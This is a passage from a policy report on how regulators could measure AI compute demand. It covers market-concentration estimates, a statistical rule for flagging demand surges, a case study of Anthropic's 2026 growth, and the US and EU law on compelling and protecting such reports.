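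The lowest figure for concentration in model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many developers' models through one account. The largest developer had 19% of use there, and no other reached 16%. But OpenRouter's customers are probably unusual, because the service mainly appeals to people who want to switch between models. The data leaves out people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from a developer. Akimitsu acknowledges that it is only a snapshot of one platform.

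These omissions could matter a great deal. Suppose a routing platform handles 10% of all model use, and three developers each have 10% of the platform's traffic. The other 90% of use is direct sales, which the same three developers split 50%, 30% and 20%. Their shares of the whole market are then 46%, 28% and 19%, and the market's HHI is about 3,300, while the HHI for the platform's traffic alone could easily be below 1,200.

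Akimitsu describes the estimates as lower bounds. Some sources group small companies as "other", and the calculation leaves that group out, which lowers the result. Suppose a source names two firms with 40% and 20% and labels the remaining 40% "other". Squaring only the named firms' shares gives 2,000. If "other" were two firms with 20% each, the true HHI would be 2,800. The method therefore gives a minimum for OpenRouter, but not necessarily for the whole market, because it can't correct for customers who never use OpenRouter.

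The cloud estimate is less sensitive to missing small firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of revenue, and even if they split it equally, they would account for 1,323 of the 1,410 points. The more serious gap is compute that companies use themselves, which produces no cloud revenue. If a provider rents out 20 million accelerator-hours and uses another 40 million to train its own models, while its rivals together rent out 80 million and use none themselves, it has 20% of sales but 43% of all compute use. A company that builds data centres only for itself would not appear in the revenue data. The data also includes ordinary cloud services, as Azure's revenue does.

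Du finds that the inference market is more concentrated, although its HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over that period the four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%, and OpenAI's from 65% to 34%. OpenAI's 34% share alone contributes 1,156 points to the HHI, slightly more than the total for OpenRouter. The two estimates clearly cover different markets.

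Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but this label uses the previous US guidelines, which applied it to markets with an HHI between 1,500 and 2,500, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market is highly concentrated. This weakens the paper's conclusion that regulators have less urgent reason to intervene. The downward trend in concentration would still be good for competition, but it may be unreliable because Du had no data on sales volumes and had to estimate market shares from proxies.

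The figure of 540 is the least useful for studying demand. Cen and colleagues report it as 0.054, on a scale where a monopoly is 1. They calculated each company's share by counting its publicly reported relationships, so renting a few hundred chips can count as much as a multibillion-dollar order. They say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

Counting relationships can also mix buyers and sellers in a single measure. If one company sells chips to ten equal customers, the sellers' HHI is 10,000 and the buyers' is 1,000. But if each of the ten relationships counts once for the seller and once for the customer, the seller has 50% of the total and each customer has 5%. The resulting HHI of 2,750 doesn't measure concentration among either buyers or sellers.

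Even the direction of change can depend on the measure. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration in their network is rising, partly because its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, has increased. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal firms, which means that the HHI fell. Both can happen when many small companies join a market. If four firms have 25% each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 2,500. If 96 tiny firms then take a combined 20% of the market and leave the original four with 20% each, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.76 and the HHI falls to about 1,600. The market has become more unequal, but the largest firms have a smaller share of it, so the HHI is the better guide for a regulator worried about a few dominant customers.

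Counting frontier models instead of their use gives a different result. Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 when the models released in 2025 are grouped by developer. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations released 68, so grouping the models by country gives an HHI above 4,000. Both counts give a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

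### What concentration does not show

Many economists would object that even an accurate HHI doesn't show whether a company has market power, meaning the ability to keep prices high or impose bad terms without losing customers. In a review of this research, Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from weaker ones. A developer might account for half of all model use simply because it has the best model, and could lose that share within months if a rival released a better one.

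Prices provide some evidence. Du notes that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and that DeepSeek then offered its own, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power and not cost, since no firm could otherwise sell reasoning so cheaply at a profit. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss, or its model may have been much cheaper to run. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need to know how many accelerator-hours each developer used per million tokens and what those hours cost.

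Regulators should also look at what customers do when prices change. If a provider raises its price by 10% and a third of its customers leave within a quarter, the provider has little market power, even with a large share. If almost nobody leaves, regulators could check whether long contracts, exclusive terms or the cost of moving data are keeping customers there. Customers may also have stayed because every other provider was full.

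A large buyer's power depends on the seller's alternatives. A customer that rents 60% of a provider's chips can normally demand a discount by threatening to leave. During a shortage that threat is much weaker, because the provider could rent the chips to someone on its waiting list. The regulator could compare the prices that large and small customers pay for the same chips and contract length, allowing for the fact that one big customer may cost less to serve than a hundred small ones.

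FTC staff are concerned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers may affect access to computing resources. To assess this, regulators would need records of which requests cloud companies refuse. Suppose a cloud company meets 95% of requests from its own AI lab and from a developer it has invested in, but only 60% of requests from their rivals. The company may be favouring its partners, or the partners may have reserved their chips a year earlier. If the gap remained among customers who asked for the same chips, in the same week and on the same terms, favouritism would be the more likely explanation.

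## Which measures would show a surge in demand?

Demand for AI compute almost always rises, so it makes more sense to define a surge as growth well above what the regulator expected than as any increase. If demand normally doubles every four months, for example, a 19% rise in one month is ordinary growth.

### A rule for spotting a surge

Logarithms make the comparison easier. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, going up by 1 always means one doubling, so demand that keeps doubling at the same pace forms a straight line. The regulator can fit a line to past months, measure how far demand usually strays from it, and raise an alarm when a new figure is much further above the line than usual. If *D* is demand in month *t*, the line is *a + bt*, and *s* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of past misses, the alarm goes off when:

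log₂ D − (a + bt) > 3s

In this invented example, the regulator fits the line to the figures for January to August and then checks each new month against it.

| Month | Demand (million accelerator-hours) | Trend | Deviation in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | −0.01 |
| February | 125 | 119 | +0.07 |
| March | 135 | 142 | −0.07 |
| April | 175 | 169 | +0.05 |
| May | 190 | 201 | −0.08 |
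| June | 250 | 239 | +0.07 |
| July | 270 | 284 | −0.07 |
| August | 350 | 338 | +0.05 |
| September | 410 | 402 | +0.03 |
| October | 520 | 478 | +0.12 |
| November | 700 | 568 | +0.30 |

The trend line rises by 0.25 doublings a month, or one doubling every four months. From January to August, demand typically differed from it by 0.072 doublings, or about 5%. The alarm therefore goes off when demand is 0.22 doublings, or 16%, above trend, which first happens in November.

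Monthly growth alone would have been a poor guide to surges in demand. Demand rose 32% in June, almost as much as the 35% rise in November, but June followed a weak month and demand was still only 5% above trend.

With only eight months of data, the true slope could be a little steeper than the fitted one. Allowing for that would raise November's threshold to about 0.32 doublings and delay the alarm until December at the earliest.

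The 3*s* threshold is a compromise. If misses follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2*s* gives a false alarm about once in 44 checks, and 3*s* about once in 740. A regulator that checked 20 companies every month would get five or six false alarms a year with the lower threshold and one every three years with the higher one. Real demand produces large misses more often than a normal distribution does, so the regulator should expect more false alarms than this.

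The rule can also miss a surge that builds slowly. If the regulator refits the line every month, gradually accelerating demand will pull the line up and never rise far above it. The regulator should therefore also track the fitted doubling time. Alternatively, it could ask each company to forecast its own growth and use that forecast as the expected path.

### Why reporting frequency matters

The longer a regulator waits for a figure, the more demand has grown by the time the figure arrives. This table assumes ordinary growth, with demand doubling every four months, and measures the wait from the start of the reporting period to the filing date.

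| Reports | Time allowed for filing | Longest wait | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Two weeks | 1.5 months | 1.3 times |
| Quarterly | One month | 4 months | 2 times |
| Half-yearly | None | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Half-yearly | Three months | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| Yearly, like the EU's data-centre energy reports | Four and a half months | 16.5 months | 17 times |

Infrequent reports also make it harder to establish a trend. Eight monthly reports span only seven months, while eight half-yearly reports span three and a half years, in which demand would grow about 1,400-fold at this rate. Hardly anyone would expect one growth rate to hold for that long, so the regulator would have no reliable trend to compare a new figure with.

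### Signals before and after capacity fills up

No single signal works both before and after a provider runs out of chips.

| Signal | When it moves | Once capacity is full |
|---|---|---|
| New reservations | Before demand, if buyers foresee it | Keep rising |
| Backlog | Before demand, but slowly | Usually keeps rising |
| Share of capacity in use | With demand | Stops rising |
| Refusals | Only when capacity runs short | Rise steeply |
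| Waiting time | After demand | Keeps rising |
| Internal share of inference | Probably after research practices change | Depends on whom the developer serves first |

New reservations are more sensitive to a surge in demand than the backlog of contracts they add to. Suppose a provider has a backlog of 500 million accelerator-hours, and signs and delivers 50 million each month. If new reservations double to 100 million, the backlog rises by only 10% that month.

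The share of capacity in use (the share of chips that are busy, not the share of peak speed that a job achieves) is a good early signal until it nears 100%. After that, refusals become the signal, but they exaggerate growth in demand. Suppose a provider has capacity of 100 million hours a month, and demand grows by the usual 19% a month, from 80 million hours to 95, 113 and then 135 million. The provider refuses nothing in the first two months, 13 million hours in the third and 35 million in the fourth. Refusals more than double in the last month although demand is exactly on trend. A regulator should apply the rule to the sum of deliveries and refusals, after removing repeat requests as far as it can.

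The internal share of inference, the fraction a developer uses for its own work, is the possible sign of automated research described earlier. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their proposed measures detect automation only after it has happened. The share is also hard to interpret in a shortage. If a developer uses 10 million hours internally and 30 million for customers, then cuts customers to 20 million because it lacks chips, the internal share rises from 25% to 33% even though internal use hasn't changed.

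### Anthropic's growth in 2026

These signals can be tested against Anthropic's first-quarter boom. On 6 May 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company's first-quarter growth, when annualized, was "80x growth per year in revenue and usage", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. The company had planned for anything from slight growth to 10x a year.

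"Annualised" means that Amodei took the growth in one quarter and assumed it would continue for a full year. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every three months, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81. Growing 10-fold in a year would mean growing about 1.8-fold every three months.

The revenue half of this claim can be checked against Anthropic's accounts, which came out months later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives most of the quarterly figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction, using the yearly total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The planned path below starts from the fourth quarter of 2025 and grows tenfold a year, the top of Amodei's range.

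| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth over previous quarter | Planned path ($ billion) | Revenue above path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | | | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 48% | 2.05 | |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 131% | 3.64 | 30% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 6.47 | 79% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 11.50 | 47% |

Revenue in the first quarter was 2.3 times the previous quarter's, which annualises to about 29 times, well below the 80 Amodei claimed. But quarterly totals average over three months, and Amodei may have been comparing the end of the quarter with its start. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $9 billion at the end of 2025. If it had tripled smoothly over the next three months, a pace that annualises to about 80 times, revenue for the quarter would have been about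 $4.1 billion, a little below the actual figure. The claim is therefore plausible for revenue, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check it for usage.

Comparing revenue with the company's own plan shows an obvious surge in the first quarter and a larger one in the second. By the third quarter, revenue was growing more slowly than the planned 78% a quarter, but it was still far above plan. A regulator using the rule would need to notice that the gap was closing, or it would keep warning of a surge that had ended.

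#### Which signals would have worked

Compute figures would have badly understated this surge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent 3.8 times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply did not change with demand. At most 27% of the compute spending went on serving customers, so if customers' use had doubled and only that part of the spending had doubled with it, the total would have risen by no more than 27%.

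Anthropic's compute shortage showed up in refusals and limits. The company said in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes how it imposed aggressive rate caps and shifted to usage-based pricing before it found more chips. A regulator with monthly counts of refusals due to lack of capacity would probably have seen the problem before Amodei spoke about it.

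Anthropic responded by renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which would give it more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips within a month. According to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers, stopped lowering some customers' limits at peak hours and raised the limits for software that connects directly to its most powerful models.

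That many chips can supply about 158 million accelerator-hours in 30 days, so Anthropic's deliveries could have jumped in May or June, months after the demand arrived. Anthropic's compute use could also rise sharply without any increase in the industry's capacity, because the chips were not new. According to Morningstar, Elon Musk said his company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

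Reservations did not give early warning in this case. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose during the surge, not before it, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. This makes sense, because a company can't reserve chips for growth it doesn't expect.

The commitments also kept rising afterwards. By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, though the June figure left out equipment leases, so the two aren't directly comparable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to the pressure on the company's margins if demand slows, and the story's headline says that its customers "can walk at any time". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier prospectus, that about 80% of planned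 spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Commitments like these would remain even if demand fell, so they can't show that a surge is over.

The commitments due soon are more informative. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts these at $69.8 billion over the 12 months from September. Anthropic's compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This implies spending of roughly $9.8 billion in the third quarter, or an annual rate of $39 billion. If payments track expenses, the company has already committed to spending almost 80% more than that rate.

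About $5 billion of the third-quarter spending went to short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity bought years ahead. Developers have little reason to pay that premium unless they need more chips than they planned for, so regular reports of short-term purchases would help reveal unexpected demand.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter partly because of lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Adding this back raises the quarter's growth from 47% to 52%, so most of the slowdown had other causes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' concerns about data retention and perhaps a summer lull as other causes.

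The delay in published figures is the most worrying part of this test. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of the year came out on 26 October, almost ten months after the first quarter began. A regulator that relied on them would have discovered the surge only after growth had slowed.

OpenAI would be the natural second case, but it has filed for a listing only confidentially, so the 2026 revenue figures journalists have reported remain unconfirmed.

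### Telling real surges from false alarms

Most alarms will probably have commercial explanations. A regulator can rule many of them out with one more figure.

When a developer launches a popular product, token and user counts jump while training hours stay on trend. If the jump comes mainly from curiosity, the next monthly report may show use falling back.

A price cut can raise usage without raising spending. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A customer with a fixed budget could then run about 67% more tasks. If the regulator applied the rule to tasks, that increase would count as a huge surge, even though spending stayed flat.

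The regulator can check whether one large contract set off the alarm by running the rule again without the biggest customer. If demand from the other customers is on trend, the biggest customer's plans explain the alarm. The surge could still be a concern, because the contract may be for an unusually large training run.

Changes in how a measure is defined are easy to miss. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that Anthropic reports gross revenue while some rivals report net revenue, which makes its sales look larger by comparison. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of model access directly and $100 million through a cloud company that keeps 30%. Its gross revenue is $200 million and its net revenue is $170 million. Switching from net to gross would raise its reported revenue by 18% without any change in sales, enough to set off the alarm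 in the invented example. When a company changes a definition, it should report at least one month under both the old definition and the new one.

Journalists can accidentally change what a figure measures. Digital Today reported Amodei's figure as 80-fold growth "from a year earlier", when he had annualised one quarter's growth. A regulator that took its figures from the press could repeat the mistake.

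If none of this explains the alarm, the regulator needs to know what the extra compute is for. In this invented example, a developer's compute use rises by 30% in three different ways.

| Million accelerator-hours | Before | More customers | Larger training run | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, experiments and evaluation | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Internal inference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
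| Service to customers | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Internal share of inference | 25% | 14% | 25% | 57% |

The total is the same in all three cases, but only automated research raises the internal share of inference. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software or investor pressure could also shift that share.

Public accounts don't show what share of compute a company uses internally. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Because the estimate combines the first three uses, the increase could come from larger training runs, automated research or both.

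Other evidence of automation could help, such as fewer researchers or a larger share of research spending going to compute. But bigger training runs also raise compute's share, so that measure isn't enough on its own. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, but that share can't exceed 100%, so it could show little further acceleration.

### Who would act, and how quickly

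The developer would normally know first and could act first. Anthropic said in its November filing that it may "imminently" meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety policy, Rijo reports. According to The Standard, the company was considering requiring people to review decisions in some of its research and development. Figures on internal inference would give a regulator some way to check a company's judgement about whether it had reached such a threshold.

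Which outside authority should handle a surge depends on its cause. A shortage that hits some customers harder than others is a matter for competition authorities, and a lasting rise in electricity use is a matter for grid planners. Egan and Heim had an unexplained training build-up in mind when they proposed giving the US Commerce Department reports on high-risk customers. Their proposal doesn't cover large-scale inference, so an agency that followed it closely might have nobody assigned to a surge in model use or automated research.

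Suppose a 90-day training run begins on the first day of a reporting period. With monthly reports and two weeks for filing, the first figures reach the regulator on about day 45, halfway through the run. With half-yearly reports and three months for filing, they arrive about six months after the run has ended. Reservations could give much more notice, because frontier training runs require months of planning and dedicated hardware.

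Demand keeps growing while the regulator investigates. In the first invented example, the November figures would arrive in mid-December, and a month of questions would last until mid-January. If demand had kept growing at November's rate of 35% a month, January's total would be 82% above November's. The regulator could save much of that month by asking for the measures it would probably need next, such as the split between training and inference, in the same report.

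A cloud company could quickly carry out a decision made by an authority with the power to intervene. Egan and Heim note that providers can restrict or cut off remote access at any time, which a seller can't do with chips it has already delivered. But cutting off a large developer would interrupt service to its customers, so a regulator would need much stronger evidence than one month of demand above a trend line.

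## Can a government lawfully require these reports and keep them confidential?

In the United States, the Constitution probably lets the government demand routine figures such as accelerator-hours, although it more strongly protects the data and models customers store in the cloud. Statutes are the bigger obstacle, because although several could compel companies to report, each covers only part of the market or limits what officials can do with the reports.

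### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, so a cloud provider can search its customers' files for its own reasons. But if it does so mainly to help the authorities, courts may treat it as a government agent, and the search must then meet the Amendment's standards. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies this rule to reports on compute use.

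The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online platforms to report these images if they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent because no law had made it scan customers' files. In another case, Facebook only had to say that it had "an independent business purpose".

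On this reasoning, a provider that passes on figures from its bills is not a government agent, but one that must search customers' training data may be. Lu thinks the January 2024 draft rule on foreign cloud customers would not have made providers government agents, because they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about. Yet Lu also argues that the rule would have led providers to examine customers' data, because they would have had to judge what a model could do. These claims are consistent only if the rule allowed providers not to find out what their customers were training.

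BIS's November 2026 rule has since made it riskier for chip exporters not to know who a foreign data centre's customers are, because the data centre's failure to disclose them now counts against the exporter. A similar rule for American cloud companies would push them to investigate their customers without explicitly ordering a search, but a court might still consider that compulsion.

Whether the provider is a government agent matters only if the provider examines something the Fourth Amendment protects. A law that makes a provider count accelerator-hours clearly compels it to act for the government, but counting those hours isn't a search if customers have no constitutionally protected privacy interest in them.

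A regulator may need a warrant to inspect a customer's data after a provider's software flags the customer as probably training a frontier model. Two federal appeals courts have held that officials go beyond the company's own search when they open files that software flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have allowed officials to open such files. Automated labels are therefore safer as a source of statistics than as a reason to inspect a customer's work without a warrant.

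### Usage records and encrypted content

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dialled were not protected, because the phone company recorded them for ordinary business reasons. Lu puts compute purchases and usage logs in the same category as dialled numbers.

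The contents of a customer's files are harder for a government to obtain, especially if only the customer holds the encryption key. Lu compares encryption to locking a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the police from working out the meaning. Lu replies that nobody can work out a modern key from general knowledge, and that the Supreme Court has since given digital records more protection.

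After Lu's article appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's location records for phones near a credit union. The Court held that this was a search even though the records covered only a short period. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine, describing such data as "qualitatively different" from phone numbers and bank records.

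Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it. Accelerator-hours have a weak claim to protection under both parts, because a customer's monthly total reveals little about anyone's private life and the provider needs it to prepare the bill. Lu's conclusion about usage records therefore probably still holds after *Chatrie*.

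Records of model access are more sensitive. A regulator can't learn anything about an individual from a developer's total token count, but it could infer when a person works, sleeps or is up at night worrying from a time-stamped log of their chatbot use. The conversations themselves resemble the emails and documents that the Court said users reasonably regard as their own. Collecting only a small sample wouldn't solve the problem, because the Court held that the amount collected doesn't matter. How far the ruling extends beyond location data is unsettled, and Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* describes a deepening split among the justices over digital evidence.

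Providers could try to get customers' consent through their contracts. Courts disagree about whether this works. One held that a user had agreed to Microsoft's scans of his cloud folders by accepting its terms, while another held that customers kept their privacy in emails even though their internet provider had a right to access them. A frontier developer whose lawyers negotiated its cloud contract would find it harder than an ordinary user to claim that it hadn't understood the terms. But when Lu checked the terms of the three largest cloud providers, none said that the provider would monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

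### The provider's rights in its own records

Lu's Fourth Amendment analysis focuses on customers, but providers can also object on their own behalf. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for their guest registers before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb to hand over information about its local hosts every month. A requirement to report every cloud customer each month looks similar enough to raise the same concern.

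Other precedents favour the regulator. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency can require reports from companies if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is relevant. In 1974 it upheld rules that make banks report large cash transactions, and many of the proposals on compute are modelled on those rules. A scheme that named only very large customers and let providers challenge a demand in court would be much closer to the banking rules than to New York's.

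Foreign customers may have no Fourth Amendment claim. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. By analogy, it probably would not protect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, though this is less clear if the company's data is on a server in Virginia.

### Facts, forecasts and judgments of risk

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply a fairly lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, to commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu argues that a report of who bought how much compute, and when, would pass. Providers already record these facts, and courts would probably accept national security as a good enough reason to require them.

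Lu expects more legal trouble if providers must say whether a customer's model could help with malicious hacking. Providers would have to decide what counts as malicious and predict what a model can do, often without seeing it. That judgment may not be "purely factual", so a court might apply a stricter test.

A later ruling supports this distinction. California had required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

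Existing law sometimes requires companies to disclose judgments as well as facts. Securities law makes listed companies describe the risks to their business, and export licence applications require certifications that involve some judgment. *Zauderer* concerned a lawyer's advertisements, so it is an imperfect guide to reports that only a regulator will read.

Requirements to report most measures of demand are easier to defend. Accelerator-hours, tokens and refused requests are facts. So is a reservation for the next six months, even if the customer later cancels, because the report describes an existing contract. A growth forecast involves judgment, but the judgment is about the company's own business rather than a political controversy. The split between training and inference is also easier to defend if the regulator defines each category, because companies then only have to sort their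 records.

Lu's strongest objection is to laws that would make providers write software to decrypt customers' data. Apple raised a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI found another way in and the courts never settled the question. A regulator can measure demand without raising this issue, because a provider can bill for an encrypted workload without reading it.

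### What each US power allows

| Law | Whose figures it can reach | What officials can use them for | Main problem for measuring demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | US companies | Defence planning and studies of US industry | Needs a link to national defence |
| Export Control Reform Act | Companies that handle controlled technology | Licensing and enforcement | Mostly misses compute rented within the United States |
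| Emergency economic powers | Transactions with a foreign interest | Responding to a declared emergency | Misses American customers |
| Statistical laws | Companies in official surveys | Statistics only | Officials can't act against a company that answers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies | Studies and enforcement | Usually produces one-off inquiries |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to covering total American demand. BIS already uses it for compulsory surveys of US industry, and anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But the information must help officials administer the Act or study whether industry can support national defence. That is easier to argue for the country's stock of AI chips than for the number of tokens a consumer app used last month. The power also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

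Export law gives BIS power to demand records and reports from companies that handle controlled chips. As described earlier, it is unsettled whether that power extends to renting out computing capacity. Companies have fewer options than usual for challenging BIS, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

The 2024 draft rule on foreign cloud customers drew on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is also the basis for US sanctions. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes legal scholars' concern that overusing these emergency powers could provoke a court challenge and endanger the sanctions system. The act lets a president who declares an emergency demand records of transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but not records of one purely American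 company renting chips from another.

Statistical agencies have wider reach but much stricter limits on how they can use the data. The Census Bureau can compel companies to answer its annual surveys and the economic census it runs every five years, but most of its monthly and quarterly surveys are voluntary, which makes them poor tools for detecting surges in demand. The Bureau of Economic Analysis does run a compulsory quarterly survey of trade in services, in which larger sellers report the cloud computing they sell abroad. They report it in dollars, without separating AI from other computing.

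The FTC used its "6(b)" power for the study of AI partnerships described earlier. This power lets it require detailed reports without first accusing anyone of breaking the law, and use the answers in a later case. The main constraint is the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which federal agencies generally need White House approval before putting the same questions to ten or more companies. Many FTC studies therefore stop at nine. The requirement could apply even to a study of the five leading AI developers, because the Act's regulations presume that questions sent to most of an industry go to at least ten companies.

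### Keeping the figures secret

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that individual shops' food-stamp sales figures were confidential under this exemption because the shops kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. Unpublished accelerator-hours should qualify on the same grounds. A company that announces its token count on an earnings call could no longer claim that the number is confidential.

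Some laws go further and require officials to withhold the information. Export law does this for licence applications unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. It is less clear whether this protection covers the new monthly reports on chips sent to US-owned data centres, since the exporters who file them don't need a licence. Companies could probably still rely on Exemption 4. Congressional committees can obtain licensing information on request, and a full committee can vote to release it.

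Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and dismissal. Leaking data given under a pledge of statistical confidentiality carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Penalties don't always deter people. A contractor for the tax authorities leaked the returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024.

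A company may also have a claim for compensation if the government discloses its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker money for disclosing trade secrets the government had explicitly promised to keep confidential. The ruling depended on that promise, so companies would want it written into a reporting law, not just posted on an agency's website.

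#### Who else in government can see them

Developers may worry more about other officials than about journalists. The November 2026 rule shows how many agencies are interested in compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

Some laws limit sharing much more than others. The FTC can pass confidential information to other law enforcement agencies that agree to protect it. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure but doesn't limit officials to using the information for statistics. Under the 2002 law on statistical confidentiality, an agency that promises to use answers only for statistics can't give identifiable answers to a prosecutor or regulator without the company's consent.

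In 1991, before the 2002 law was passed, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Energy Information Administration had to share companies' survey answers with antitrust enforcers. A compute survey without that law's protection could face a similar demand, and companies that expected one would have a reason to understate their figures.

A strict barrier stops the people who notice a problem from acting on it. If a statistical agency saw one developer's internal inference triple in a month, it could publish an industry total, altered to hide individual companies' figures, but it could not tell BIS or the FTC which developer it was.

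#### If someone steals the database

If hackers stole a central file of chip reservations, foreign governments and stock traders could learn what several frontier developers were planning. The US government has failed to protect sensitive information before. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and prosecutors later said that traders had used at least 157 stolen earnings announcements to make more than $4 million. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS.

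Secrecy laws do not reduce this risk. An agency can reduce it by collecting less detail, storing names separately from figures, and deleting company-level data once it is no longer useful enough to justify the risk of keeping it. It could also use the cryptographic methods described earlier to avoid creating a central file of company figures that someone could steal.

### Professional secrecy in the European Union

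Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union places a general duty on EU officials not to disclose confidential information about companies, their business relations or their costs, even after they leave their jobs. A breach can make the EU liable for damages. In 1985 the EU's top court ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had informed on the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, after the Commission failed to protect his identity.

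Article 78 of the AI Act adds more specific rules. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. These rules are stricter than most of the American laws above. The deletion rule could also hinder trend analysis, because a regulator that had deleted last year's figures couldn't compare them with this year's. Regulators could partly solve this by keeping industry totals and deleting company figures, but nobody could then recalculate the totals if a company changed its definitions.

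In competition cases, the Commission can use the information it collects only for the purpose for which it asked. Interpreting a similar limit in 1992, the EU's top court ruled that national authorities couldn't use companies' answers to the Commission as evidence in their own cases, but could consider them when deciding whether to open an investigation. An AI company can therefore expect a confidential answer to influence officials even where they can't cite it.

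The EU's law on public access to documents lets an overriding public interest outweigh a company's commercial interests. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such test, so the EU is less protective in this respect.

### The case against collecting the data

#### Privacy advocates

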